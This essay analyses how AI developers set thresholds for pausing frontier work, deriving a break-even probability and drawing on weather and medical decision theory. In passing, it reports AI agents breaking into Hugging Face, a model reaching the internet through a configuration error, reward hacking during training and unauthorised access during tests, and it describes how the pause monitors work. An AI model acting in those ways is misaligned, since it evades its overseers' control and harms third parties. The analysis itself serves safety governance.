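# Setting the threshold for pausing AI systems

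## What a pause trigger is and the two ways it can fail

A pause trigger is a rule that stops some activity of an AI system when evidence of danger passes a set level. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have written such rules into their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these models, lists a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the developer has protections in place. These rules are meant to prevent irreparable harm, which could happen if a model helped someone make a biological weapon or if its developer lost control of it.

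AI developers do sometimes pause training. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two months later its rival Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its latest model by at least six weeks, though no particular incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

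Someone at each company had to decide how much evidence would justify a pause, and that amount is the threshold. A developer who sets it low will often stop harmless work, and one who sets it high may carry on into a disaster that a pause would have prevented.

### The four parts of a trigger

A usable pause trigger specifies which activity stops, what evidence to monitor, what level of that evidence starts the pause, and what must happen before work restarts.

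OpenAI adopted an unusually concrete pause trigger in the summer of 2026, after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code.) OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring. The rule covers every model at least as capable as one named Sol, both in tests with tools and in reinforcement learning with tools, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token, roughly each fragment of a word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which search the model's reasoning and actions for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely violation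 of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Under the half-hour clause, staff must disprove danger to continue the run, so a doubtful case ends in a pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes the same approach to whole training runs, arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A complete trigger therefore also needs a default for when evidence is missing or unclear.

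OpenAI's alert rule lacks a stated restart condition, and other rules lack more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that grades company policies, quotes one developer's promise to pause development and deployment if it finds "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate". The promise specifies which activities would pause and loosely implies that they may resume once the protections are sufficient for the risk. But two managers could look at the same test results and disagree in good faith about whether to pause. The study scored the commitment at 25 per cent and recommended tying it to clear thresholds, so that the decision to pause is unambiguous.

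Restart conditions can be just as vague. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline and plans to keep them offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't said what those safeguards would look like. Without a test for lifting such a restriction, a developer can end it too early out of impatience or prolong it needlessly out of caution.

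A developer can express the level that triggers a pause as a probability of harm or as something a model is able to do, which is called a capability threshold. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working ways to exploit them. That definition doesn't include a probability, but whoever set the threshold must have had some view of how likely harm becomes once a model can do such things.

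### From a single run to a whole industry

Stopping one agent for an hour and stopping the world's frontier research for a year are both pauses, but demanding the same evidence for each would be odd.

A single suspicious run is the least disruptive thing to stop, because a false alarm only means that someone has to run the task again. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a detector for models that try to break out of a test environment. The detector blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and only then alerts a human.

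Halting all tool use by a model is a bigger step, because it stops harmless work as well as suspicious work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each workload to see whether it could safely resume. OpenAI reported that meeting the new security standards brought great cost and delay to its research.

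Pausing a training run mainly causes delay. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from where they stopped or from an earlier point. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, which had begun to find ways of collecting rewards without doing its tasks, and resumed from a copy saved before the behavior appeared. However, saved copies don't keep a company from falling behind its competitors. WPXI reported that Amodei called his six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

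With a public release, going ahead is harder to reverse than pausing. A company that holds a model back can still release it a month later, but a company that has released one can only withdraw access, not undo what people have already done with it. If the company published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies either. OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 over what the model might do in cyberattacks, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

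The broadest pause would stop frontier work across the whole industry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", with which governments around the world would block any training run that uses more than a critical amount of computing power. A mistaken pause on that scale would delay every developer and everyone waiting for their products. Governments would also have to agree to start the pause and to end it, and after a false alarm they might not agree to a second one.

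A needless stop can mean repeating one task or losing a year of the world's research, and stops also differ in how much danger they can remove. A developer with one threshold for everything would have to either halt the whole company over every odd line in a log or ignore such lines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates at least two cases. A model that reaches "High" capability stays unreleased until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. At "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Developers can also do more checking before a stop that would disrupt more work. Anthropic's detector ends a single test task without human involvement, while OpenAI gives three teams half an hour before it expects them to interrupt a training run.

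### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever the activity, the developer chooses between pausing and going on without knowing which of two situations it is in.

| | Going on would lead to catastrophe | Going on would do no catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | The pause prevents the catastrophe or reduces it, at the price of a delay | Unnecessary pause, or false alarm: the developer pays for a delay that averts nothing |
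| **Go on** | Missed pause: the catastrophe happens, though a pause would have prevented or reduced it | Work continues and nothing is lost |

The labels are narrower than in everyday usage. A model that wipes a customer's database is not safe in the ordinary sense, but it belongs in the right-hand column because the harm is not catastrophic. If a catastrophe would have happened with or without a pause, continuing was not strictly a missed pause.

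A pause can turn out to be unnecessary and still have been a sensible decision. Suppose a family sets off on holiday and, ten minutes down the road, nobody can remember switching off the iron. Going back would cost £20 in fuel and lost time. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the iron is on and will start a fire, which would cost £200,000. The expected loss of a choice is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Driving on has an expected loss of £200,000 × 1/1,000, or £200, compared with a certain £20 for going back. The family should turn round, even though the journey home will prove needless on 999 such trips out of 1,000.

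If the iron has a cut-out that lowers the chance to 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from driving on falls to £2 and they should keep going. The break-even probability, at which the two choices have the same expected loss, is somewhere between those two probabilities.

The calculation assumes that going back prevents the fire. If the house might already be burning when the family arrives, the trip is worth less. The family also has the advantage of finding out whether the iron was on. A developer that pauses, repairs something and resumes will often never learn whether a catastrophe was coming, and one that continues without trouble may only have been lucky.

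### Why a lower threshold costs false alarms

In a made-up example, a monitor gives each of 1,000 agent runs a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and 10 of the runs are dangerous. With the threshold at 80, the monitor stops 6 of the dangerous runs and 20 of the 990 safe ones. Lowering the threshold to 50 raises those numbers to 9 and 150. The monitor then catches 3 more dangerous runs but needlessly stops 130 more safe ones, which is worthwhile if letting a dangerous run through does more harm than about 43 needless stops.

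Changing the threshold could not have reduced both errors. A lower threshold stops every run that the higher one stopped, plus some others, each of which is either a real danger or a false alarm. Lowering the threshold can therefore only reduce missed dangers and add false alarms, while raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the developer needs a monitor that better distinguishes dangerous runs from safe ones, such as one that stops the same 9 dangerous runs but only 20 safe ones.

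Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026 with its training environments, the artificial settings in which a model practises tasks. Automated monitors flagged some environments as faulty, for instance because a model could cheat in them, and human reviewers decided what to do about each flag. The reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should let fewer faults through but will probably delay more good environments. It is also trying to make the flags more precise, which is the only one of the two changes that can reduce both errors.

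A threshold is of little use when the evidence reveals almost nothing about the danger. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during several cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic later reported in an assessment of those incidents that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Pausing on weaker signs in those audits might well have only delayed models at random. Anthropic added tests for the behaviour itself, including a deliberately faulty hacking exercise that a model can solve only by breaking the limits set for it.

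Gathering better evidence takes computing power and time. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity being monitored. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of noticing something worrying, and its staff then have 30 minutes to clear it, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour even if everyone follows the rule. A longer review would prevent more unnecessary pauses but give a harmful run more time to do damage. One way around this is to pause the risky part and study the rest, as OpenAI did when it kept its largest planned training run on hold and used smaller runs to test its safeguards.

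### What the two sides dispute

The usual argument for a low threshold is that even a small probability of catastrophe is reason enough to pause, because the possible losses are so unequal. A company can recover from losing money and time to an unnecessary pause, but a missed pause might lead to a great many deaths or the loss of human control over the future, and there may be no recovering from that.

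Critics dispute both halves of the comparison. They argue that an unnecessary pause could do more than economic harm, since delaying useful AI may also delay treatments that would save lives. They also doubt that the pause would prevent the catastrophe, because a rival may build the same system, or the developer may restart knowing no more than before. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of pausing, includes a case in which safety research achieves nothing during a 12-month pause, and calculates how the effect on the probability of catastrophe depends on the month the pause begins. These doubts are not limited to people who want to go faster. According to WPXI, Amodei wrote in the essay announcing Anthropic's six-week delay that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian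 states would build it first.

Both objections can be quantified. If delay leads to deaths, an unnecessary pause does more harm, and the threshold should be higher. If a pause removes only half of the danger, it is roughly half as valuable. Neither objection shows that the threshold should be high, because that depends on how large these effects are. Stopping one agent for an hour delays no cures and gives competitors no lead, so the objections barely weaken the case for a low threshold there. They are much stronger when a single company proposes to stop for months while its competitors continue.

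## The break-even probability

The break-even probability for the family that may have left the iron on is £20 divided by £200,000, or 1 in 10,000. A developer deciding whether to pause can make a similar calculation, except that a pause may leave some of the danger in place.

### Deriving the threshold

C is the full cost of the pause, including losses beyond the developer's own money, and it applies whether or not the danger was real. L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and p is the probability that it happens if work continues. The effectiveness of the pause, e, is the fraction of p that the pause removes. If p is 1 per cent and the pause halves it, e is 0.5 and a risk of 0.5 per cent remains.

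Going on costs nothing unless the catastrophe happens, so its expected loss is pL. Pausing costs C for certain and leaves a probability of p(1 − e), so its expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. The developer should pause when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL. The right-hand side is the expected loss that the pause averts, so the pause has to avert more than it costs. Dividing by eL gives

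p > C/(eL)

and the break-even probability is p* = C/(eL).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-week pause costs $2 billion and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Then p* is 2/(0.5 × 1,000), which is 0.004, or 0.4 per cent. If the developer puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion from continuing and $7 billion from pausing, which includes the $2 billion cost of the pause and $5 billion for the remaining risk. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, continuing is better, with an expected loss of $1 billion against $2.5 billion for pausing.

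For a loss of $100 trillion, p* drops to 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 25,000. People who argue that even a tiny probability of catastrophe justifies a pause rely on numbers like these. But the threshold is this low only if the pause substantially reduces the risk. If the developer restarts after removing only 1 per cent of the risk, the threshold is fifty times higher.

| p* for a pause costing $2 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
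|---|---|---|
| **Pause removes 50% of the risk** | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| **Pause removes 1% of the risk** | 20% | 0.2% |

A large loss alone therefore does not make the threshold low. A developer facing a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 trillion should not spend $2 billion on a pause that removes 1 per cent of the risk, because the pause would avert only $1 billion of expected loss. If the pause removed 0.1 per cent of the risk, p* would be 200 per cent, so the pause would not be worth its cost even if catastrophe were certain.

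The formula compares continuing with only one particular pause. A developer facing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe has other options, such as a longer pause with a better plan or abandoning the project. A high p* for a weak pause is therefore a reason to look for a stronger pause rather than to carry on regardless.

### The same threshold in terms of the two errors

Textbooks usually give the threshold as the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from both errors, where each loss is how much worse the error is than the right choice in the same situation.

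If continuing would be harmless, pausing causes a loss of C and continuing causes none, so the net loss from an unnecessary pause is C. If continuing would lead to catastrophe, it causes a loss of L, while pausing causes a loss of C plus the part of L that it fails to prevent, (1 − e)L. The net loss from a missed pause is therefore eL − C. The two net losses add up to eL, so the textbook threshold is also C/(eL).

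If the loss is $1 trillion and a pause halves the risk, an unnecessary pause has a net cost of $2 billion and a missed one has a net cost of $498 billion. The threshold is 2/(2 + 498), again 0.4 per cent. The loss ratio is 498/2, or 249, so the developer should pause once the odds of catastrophe exceed 1 to 249. Dividing C by L gives 0.2 per cent, which is correct only if the pause removes all the risk.

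*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to releasing a model. Its ratio is the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and a developer should deploy only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most one over that ratio. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay would allow a release at odds of up to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 per cent.

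### Rain on a building site

Meteorologists were using this rule long before anyone applied it to AI. *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* reports that Ångström's papers of 1919 and 1922 described users of weather warnings by the ratio of protection cost to value at risk. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the modern version to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier. In this cost-loss model, someone either pays C to protect against bad weather or risks losing L. Protection is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather is above C/L. This is the pause formula with e equal to 1, since the model assumes that protection works completely.

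*The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972) gives figures for a construction job in Los Angeles. The worst loss, from more than 1.5 inches of rain on an unprotected site, is set at 1, and full protection costs 0.333 on the same scale. If the day will bring either a downpour that heavy or no rain, a builder choosing between full protection and none should protect the site once the chance of a downpour exceeds one third.

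The builder could also take weaker precautions, which cost only 0.159. A downpour would then still do damage of 0.523, so these precautions prevent 0.477 of the loss. Their threshold is 0.159/0.477, which is again one third. They cost less than half as much as full protection but also prevent less than half as much damage, so they give the builder no reason to act sooner. (Here e is the share of the damage prevented, not the share of the probability removed, but the effect on expected loss is the same.)

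Thompson also surveyed American businesses and estimated that weather cost the country $12.7 billion a year, of which adequate warnings could avert only $5.3 billion. A day's notice of a hurricane gives people time to move their cars and aircraft, but not bridges. Treating the full $12.7 billion as avoidable would set the threshold at less than half its proper level. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where people often quote the size of the catastrophe without asking how much of the danger a pause would remove.

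The cost-loss rule minimises average losses over many decisions, which suits a builder who faces rain every winter and can absorb a bad week. Thompson expected users with limited capital to take precautions at lower probabilities, because a run of losses could ruin them. In his calculations for Seattle, a cautious user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.4 takes precautions at a 25 per cent chance of rain instead of 40 per cent. The loss of human control over the future cannot be averaged over many decisions either. If L includes only money, p* will be too high for anyone who could not recover from the loss.

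### Treating a suspected blood clot

Doctors face a similar choice when they have to decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should withhold treatment, order a test or treat straight away. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula for when no further test is available. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. For pausing an AI system, B corresponds to the net harm of failing to pause when necessary, and H to the harm of pausing unnecessarily.

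For example, a patient may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. About 25 per cent of patients with an embolism die without the blood thinner heparin, which cuts deaths by 70 to 90 per cent, according to *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*. Heparin can also cause life-threatening bleeding. For illustration, we assume that it kills 1 in 100 patients who take it, whether or not they have a clot.

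If heparin cuts deaths by 80 per cent, it saves 20 of every 100 patients who have a clot and kills 1, for a net benefit of 19. The treatment threshold is 1/(1 + 19/1), or 5 per cent. The pause formula gives the same answer when C is 1 death per 100, L is 25 and e is 0.8.

A doctor who treats at a probability of 10 per cent will therefore give nine patients out of ten a dangerous drug they didn't need, and will still save lives. Of 1,000 such patients, 25 would die without treatment. With treatment, 15 would die, 5 of the clot and 10 of bleeding.

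When a test is available, Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds define a middle range of probabilities in which the doctor should test before deciding whether to treat. Below that range, even a positive result would not make the disease likely enough to justify treatment, once the doctor allows for the risks of testing. Above it, a negative result would not make the disease unlikely enough to withhold treatment. A developer can use the same reasoning to decide whether to wait for more evidence, because an extra week of evaluations helps only if some possible result would change the decision.

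Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same event twice. Doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent, such as a second clot. They may then count that event once in the probability of disease and again in the measure of harm.

AI developers could make a related mistake by confusing the probability that a model is dangerous with the probability that it causes a catastrophe. The 0.4 per cent threshold applies to the probability of a catastrophe. If only one dangerous model in ten would cause a catastrophe, the matching threshold is a 4 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. A developer who paused at a 0.4 per cent chance of the model being dangerous would pause far too readily.

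### How much evidence is enough, and who decides

Philosophers of science make a more general version of this argument, called the argument from inductive risk. The more serious a mistake would be, the more evidence a person should demand before accepting a claim. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, given how serious a mistake would be. People should want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

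Rudner also wanted to know what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before setting off the first atomic explosion. He wondered whether they had consciously considered the problem in that form at all.

"It is safe to continue this training run" is a hypothesis of the same kind. If a catastrophe would cause a $1 trillion loss and a pause would halve the risk, a developer should accept the hypothesis only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is above 99.6 per cent. With a $100 trillion loss, the figure is 99.996 per cent. OpenAI's half-hour rule also sets a standard of proof, though not a numerical one, by requiring staff to show conclusively that an alarm is false.

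The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report the probability and leave the decision to somebody else. He pointed out that one finding can bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof will suit them all.

Weather forecasting supports Jeffrey's argument. A forecaster who must announce either "rain" or "no rain" will normally choose the more likely one. Thompson pointed out that such a forecast in effect assumes a cost-loss ratio of one half, so it will mislead a farmer whose ratio is one tenth. A forecast of "a 30 per cent chance of rain" lets the farmer and the builder each apply their own threshold. Thompson estimated that better use of forecasts, with the uncertainty stated, could save the United States $322 million a year without any advance in forecasting science.

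Rudner had anticipated the objection. He answered that to report a probability of 0.3 per cent, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3 per cent, which again requires a value judgment. This answer seems weak, because a person can be fairly confident of rain without first accepting a hypothesis about how confident to be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion on the practical ground that scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid making value judgments. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, also holds that values have a place in assessing evidence.

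AI evaluations show why Jeffrey's division of labour is hard to maintain. Before anyone can calculate how often a model gives harmful answers, someone has to decide whether borderline answers count. Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule produces a higher harm rate for the same model. An evaluator who mainly fears missing a danger will probably choose the stricter rule, while one who fears delaying a useful product may not. The harm rate that the decision-maker receives as a fact therefore already depends on the evaluator's view of which error is worse.

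Jeffrey's advice is still useful, though incomplete. Evaluators should report a range for the probability and explain how they scored unclear cases, rather than give only a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Whoever sets the threshold should be answerable for both kinds of error. They should also set it before the results arrive, because a manager who has just seen an estimate of 0.5 per cent can easily find reasons to set the threshold at 0.6 per cent and avoid a pause.

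The developer is poorly placed to set the threshold alone, because it pays much of the cost of a pause but would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the developer could lose at most $100 billion of its own money in the $1 trillion catastrophe, and pays the whole $2 billion for a pause that removes half the risk. If it counted only its own losses, its threshold would be 4 per cent, ten times the threshold that counts everyone's losses. It would then pause too late even if evaluators estimated the probability honestly, which is a good reason for a regulator or another outside body to have a say in the value of L.

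### Which input deserves the most effort

Doubling the cost of a pause doubles p*, while doubling either the loss or the effectiveness halves it. An error of a given proportion therefore matters about as much in any of the three inputs, which differ mainly in how inaccurate their estimates are likely to be. A developer can probably estimate the cost of a two-week pause to within a factor of two or three. Reasonable people might disagree about the loss by a factor of a hundred, and about the effectiveness by nearly as much. The errors also multiply. If all three estimates are wrong by a factor of three, each in the direction that raises the threshold, p* will be 27 times too high.

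Hospitals already have this problem with preventive treatment for blood clots in the veins. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism* compared decision analysis with four other ways of choosing the risk level at which to treat. The thresholds varied more than tenfold, and the share of patients classed as high risk varied more than thirtyfold. A threshold of 1.5 per cent put 14 per cent of eligible patients in the high-risk group. Physicians who were asked directly favoured a threshold of at least 5.4 per cent, which would have covered fewer than 4 per cent of patients.

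However, a very uncertain input isn't always worth studying. Suppose the developer is fairly sure that p is about 1 per cent and that a $2 billion pause would remove half the risk. Pausing is then right for any loss above $400 billion, so the developer doesn't need to settle whether the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion. If the pause would remove only 1 per cent of the risk, the break-even loss rises to $20 trillion, and the choice between those two estimates of L determines whether to pause.

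Rearranging the formula shows that a pause is worth taking when its effectiveness, e, is above C/(pL). With p at 1 per cent and a loss of $1 trillion, the $2 billion pause must remove at least 20 per cent of the risk. Whether it would do so is easier to judge than the cost of a catastrophe, because the developer can go through the work planned for the two weeks and ask what difference each item would make. A 20 per cent reduction may be realistic if the team plans to fix a known fault in its monitoring, but probably isn't if it plans only to wait and run the same tests again.

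Effectiveness usually deserves the most effort of the three inputs to p*. It is very uncertain and, unlike the size of the catastrophe, largely within the developer's power to improve by planning the pause better. Suppose p is 0.3 per cent and the loss is $1 trillion. A $2 billion pause that removes half the risk has a threshold of 0.4 per cent, so the developer should continue. If better preparation raises the share of risk removed to three quarters at no extra cost, the threshold falls to about 0.27 per cent, and the developer should pause.

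When p is close to the threshold p*, p needs to be estimated as carefully as p*. A tenfold error in either can reverse the decision, and there is often little evidence for estimating p. If p is clearly several times higher or lower than p* under every reasonable set of inputs, the developer can stop refining the estimates and act.

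## Putting values on the two errors

The $2 billion cost of a two-week pause was invented. OpenAI wrote of great cost and delay after its 2026 stop, and Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "substantial", but neither description gives a number to use in the formula. A developer has to estimate C from its parts, and then do the same for L.

### What an unnecessary pause costs

A company that stops a training run still pays for its chips, buildings and staff. Suppose these cost $60 million a day, or $840 million over a two-week pause. The company loses all of that only if everything stands idle. If it can switch two thirds of its resources to other work, such as serving customers or testing safeguards, it loses $280 million. Investigating the alarm might add $40 million.

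Customers also have to wait. Suppose the new model would be worth $120 million a day more to them than the models they already use, after subtracting the cost of running it. A two-week wait then costs them $1.68 billion, which brings the total to $2 billion.

That $1.68 billion already includes the developer's delayed revenue, because revenue is the share of the benefit that customers pay the developer. Adding lost sales would count the same money twice. If some customers buy from a rival during the pause, the developer loses those sales, but society loses much less.

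Withdrawing a model that people already use would probably do more harm per day than delaying a new one. A hospital that has built its appointment system around a model would need a replacement at once, while a hospital waiting for a better model could carry on as before.

These sums assume that later models still arrive on time. If the pause also pushes back every later model by two weeks, people lose two weeks of the benefits of each one. Many of those benefits would be commercial, but some could be medical, in which case people would die because of the delay. A false alarm may also make people slower to believe the next warning.

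### When a delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and he still takes that danger seriously. He compares developing superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease. The surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease will, so refusing surgery isn't the safe choice.

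If he is right, C includes deaths as well as money. In the most extreme version of the argument, superintelligence ends nearly all deaths on the day it arrives, and a two-week pause delays that day by two weeks. The delay would cause about 2.4 million deaths, among people who die in the last two weeks before the cures arrive. People who die during the pause itself would have died anyway, since the cures don't exist yet.

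Suppose the catastrophe is human extinction, which would kill all 8 billion people alive, and the pause removes half the risk. The expected number of lives saved is then 4 billion times p. The break-even probability is 2.4 million divided by 4 billion, or 0.06 per cent, about 1 in 1,700. For a year-long pause, which would lead to 62 million deaths on the same assumptions, the break-even probability is about 1.6 per cent.

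These thresholds are probably too high, because they rest on optimistic assumptions about AI. If superintelligence at first prevented only a tenth of deaths, the threshold for the two-week pause would be 0.006 per cent. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly. New treatments also have to go through clinical trials, and if promising drugs are already queuing for them, one that joins the queue two weeks late may reach patients no later. And if only one company pauses, its competitors may still develop the cures on schedule.

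But the number of deaths is so large that even a small share outweighs the commercial costs. At $10 million a life, a figure American regulators use, $2 billion equals 200 deaths. A pause that delayed the end of most disease by one day would lead to hundreds of times that many.

### Launching now or never

In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it people would live another 40 years on average, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007).

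If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years after a launch. Launching therefore increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the cut-off is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. It rises to 67 per cent if those 60 years would be twice as good as life is now, because they then count as 120.

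Neither 97 nor 33 per cent is a pause threshold, because a developer that pauses still expects to launch later. Suppose launching today has a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would cut that to 5 per cent. Launching today gives people 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 more years on average. On Bostrom's figures, about 1 person in 40 dies during a year of waiting, so launching next year gives 0.975 × 0.95 × 1,400, or about 1,297 years. Waiting is better, even though today's risk is far below 97 per cent.

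Bostrom built separate models to compare launch dates, and he warns that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy. Anyone who quotes the 97 per cent figure as an argument against a temporary pause is therefore misusing it.

### What Bostrom's critics reject

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, measures their well-being instead of asking what they want, and never mentions their consent. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result. But Bostrom also thinks that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, and allowing for this caution in his later models often delays the best launch date.

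Häggström would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is true, but it means his calculation is advice to whoever has the right to decide, and no company can treat it as permission to go ahead. Consent is also a problem for pausing, since people with fatal illnesses may not agree to wait.

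In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit argued that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, and that concern for children favours waiting while concern for parents favours hurrying, so the two might roughly cancel out. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

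Another commenter pointed out that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, which would probably have ended in extinction long ago. Bostrom said in the discussion that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view overall, but that he considers it one part of a more plausible view and worth working out by itself.

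A footnote in Bostrom's paper supports the critics. It lets x mean the expected share of humanity that the launch would kill. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would be exactly as good as one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would surely refuse the certain killing. A 97 per cent chance of extinction seems even worse, because the certain killing would leave 240 million survivors who could continue humanity.

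Some commenters asked why AI should be the only route to longer lives, when ordinary medical research might also slow ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress in that research would be a reason to launch AI later. Such progress would also reduce the harm of a pause, because C should include only deaths that AI would prevent and nothing else would.

The critics give good reasons to think that Bostrom undervalues what extinction would destroy. Those reasons support raising L, but they don't show that C consists only of money. A developer should count lives on both sides, but the cost side should include only the lives that the particular pause would delay saving.

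### Pricing a missed pause

Governments put a money value on preventing deaths when they decide how strict a safety rule should be. The US federal government generally uses $10 million per death, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and it reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to escape certain death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

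We can use this figure to estimate L for disasters of different sizes. Suppose a missed pause leads to a cyberattack that does $20 billion of damage and kills 100 people. The deaths add $1 billion, so L is $21 billion. For a $2 billion pause that removes half the risk, p* is 19 per cent. If L were below $4 billion, the pause would not be worth its cost even if the attack were certain.

Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States and cost nearly 4 per cent of GDP, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). With American GDP now at about $31 trillion, a national disaster on that scale would cost roughly $14 trillion, more than nine tenths of it from the deaths. At that cost, the threshold for pausing falls to 0.03 per cent, or 1 in 3,500.

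A catastrophe that killed all 340 million people in the United States would cost $3,400 trillion. That makes the threshold p* about 1 in 850,000, or 1 in 1.1 million if a life is worth $13 million. Human extinction would kill 8 billion people, for a loss of $80,000 trillion and a threshold of 1 in 20 million if C is still $2 billion.

### Multiplying one life by a whole population

Multiplying the value of a statistical life in this way is doubtful. The $3,400 trillion figure is about 110 times American GDP, so the country could never pay it. A person who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death can't pay $1 million to avoid a 10 per cent risk, and would probably find each additional dollar harder to give up.

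The problem mostly disappears near the threshold, however, where the risk to each person is tiny. At a probability of 1 in 850,000, a pause that removes half the risk spares each American a 1 in 1.7 million chance of dying. At $10 million a life, that is worth about $6 per person, which is also roughly what a $2 billion pause costs each American. Regulators use the value of a statistical life for small risks like this. Multiplying that value by the risk becomes unreliable when the risk is large, but at a risk of 10 per cent, a $2 billion pause would be worthwhile even if a life were valued at a small fraction of the official figure.

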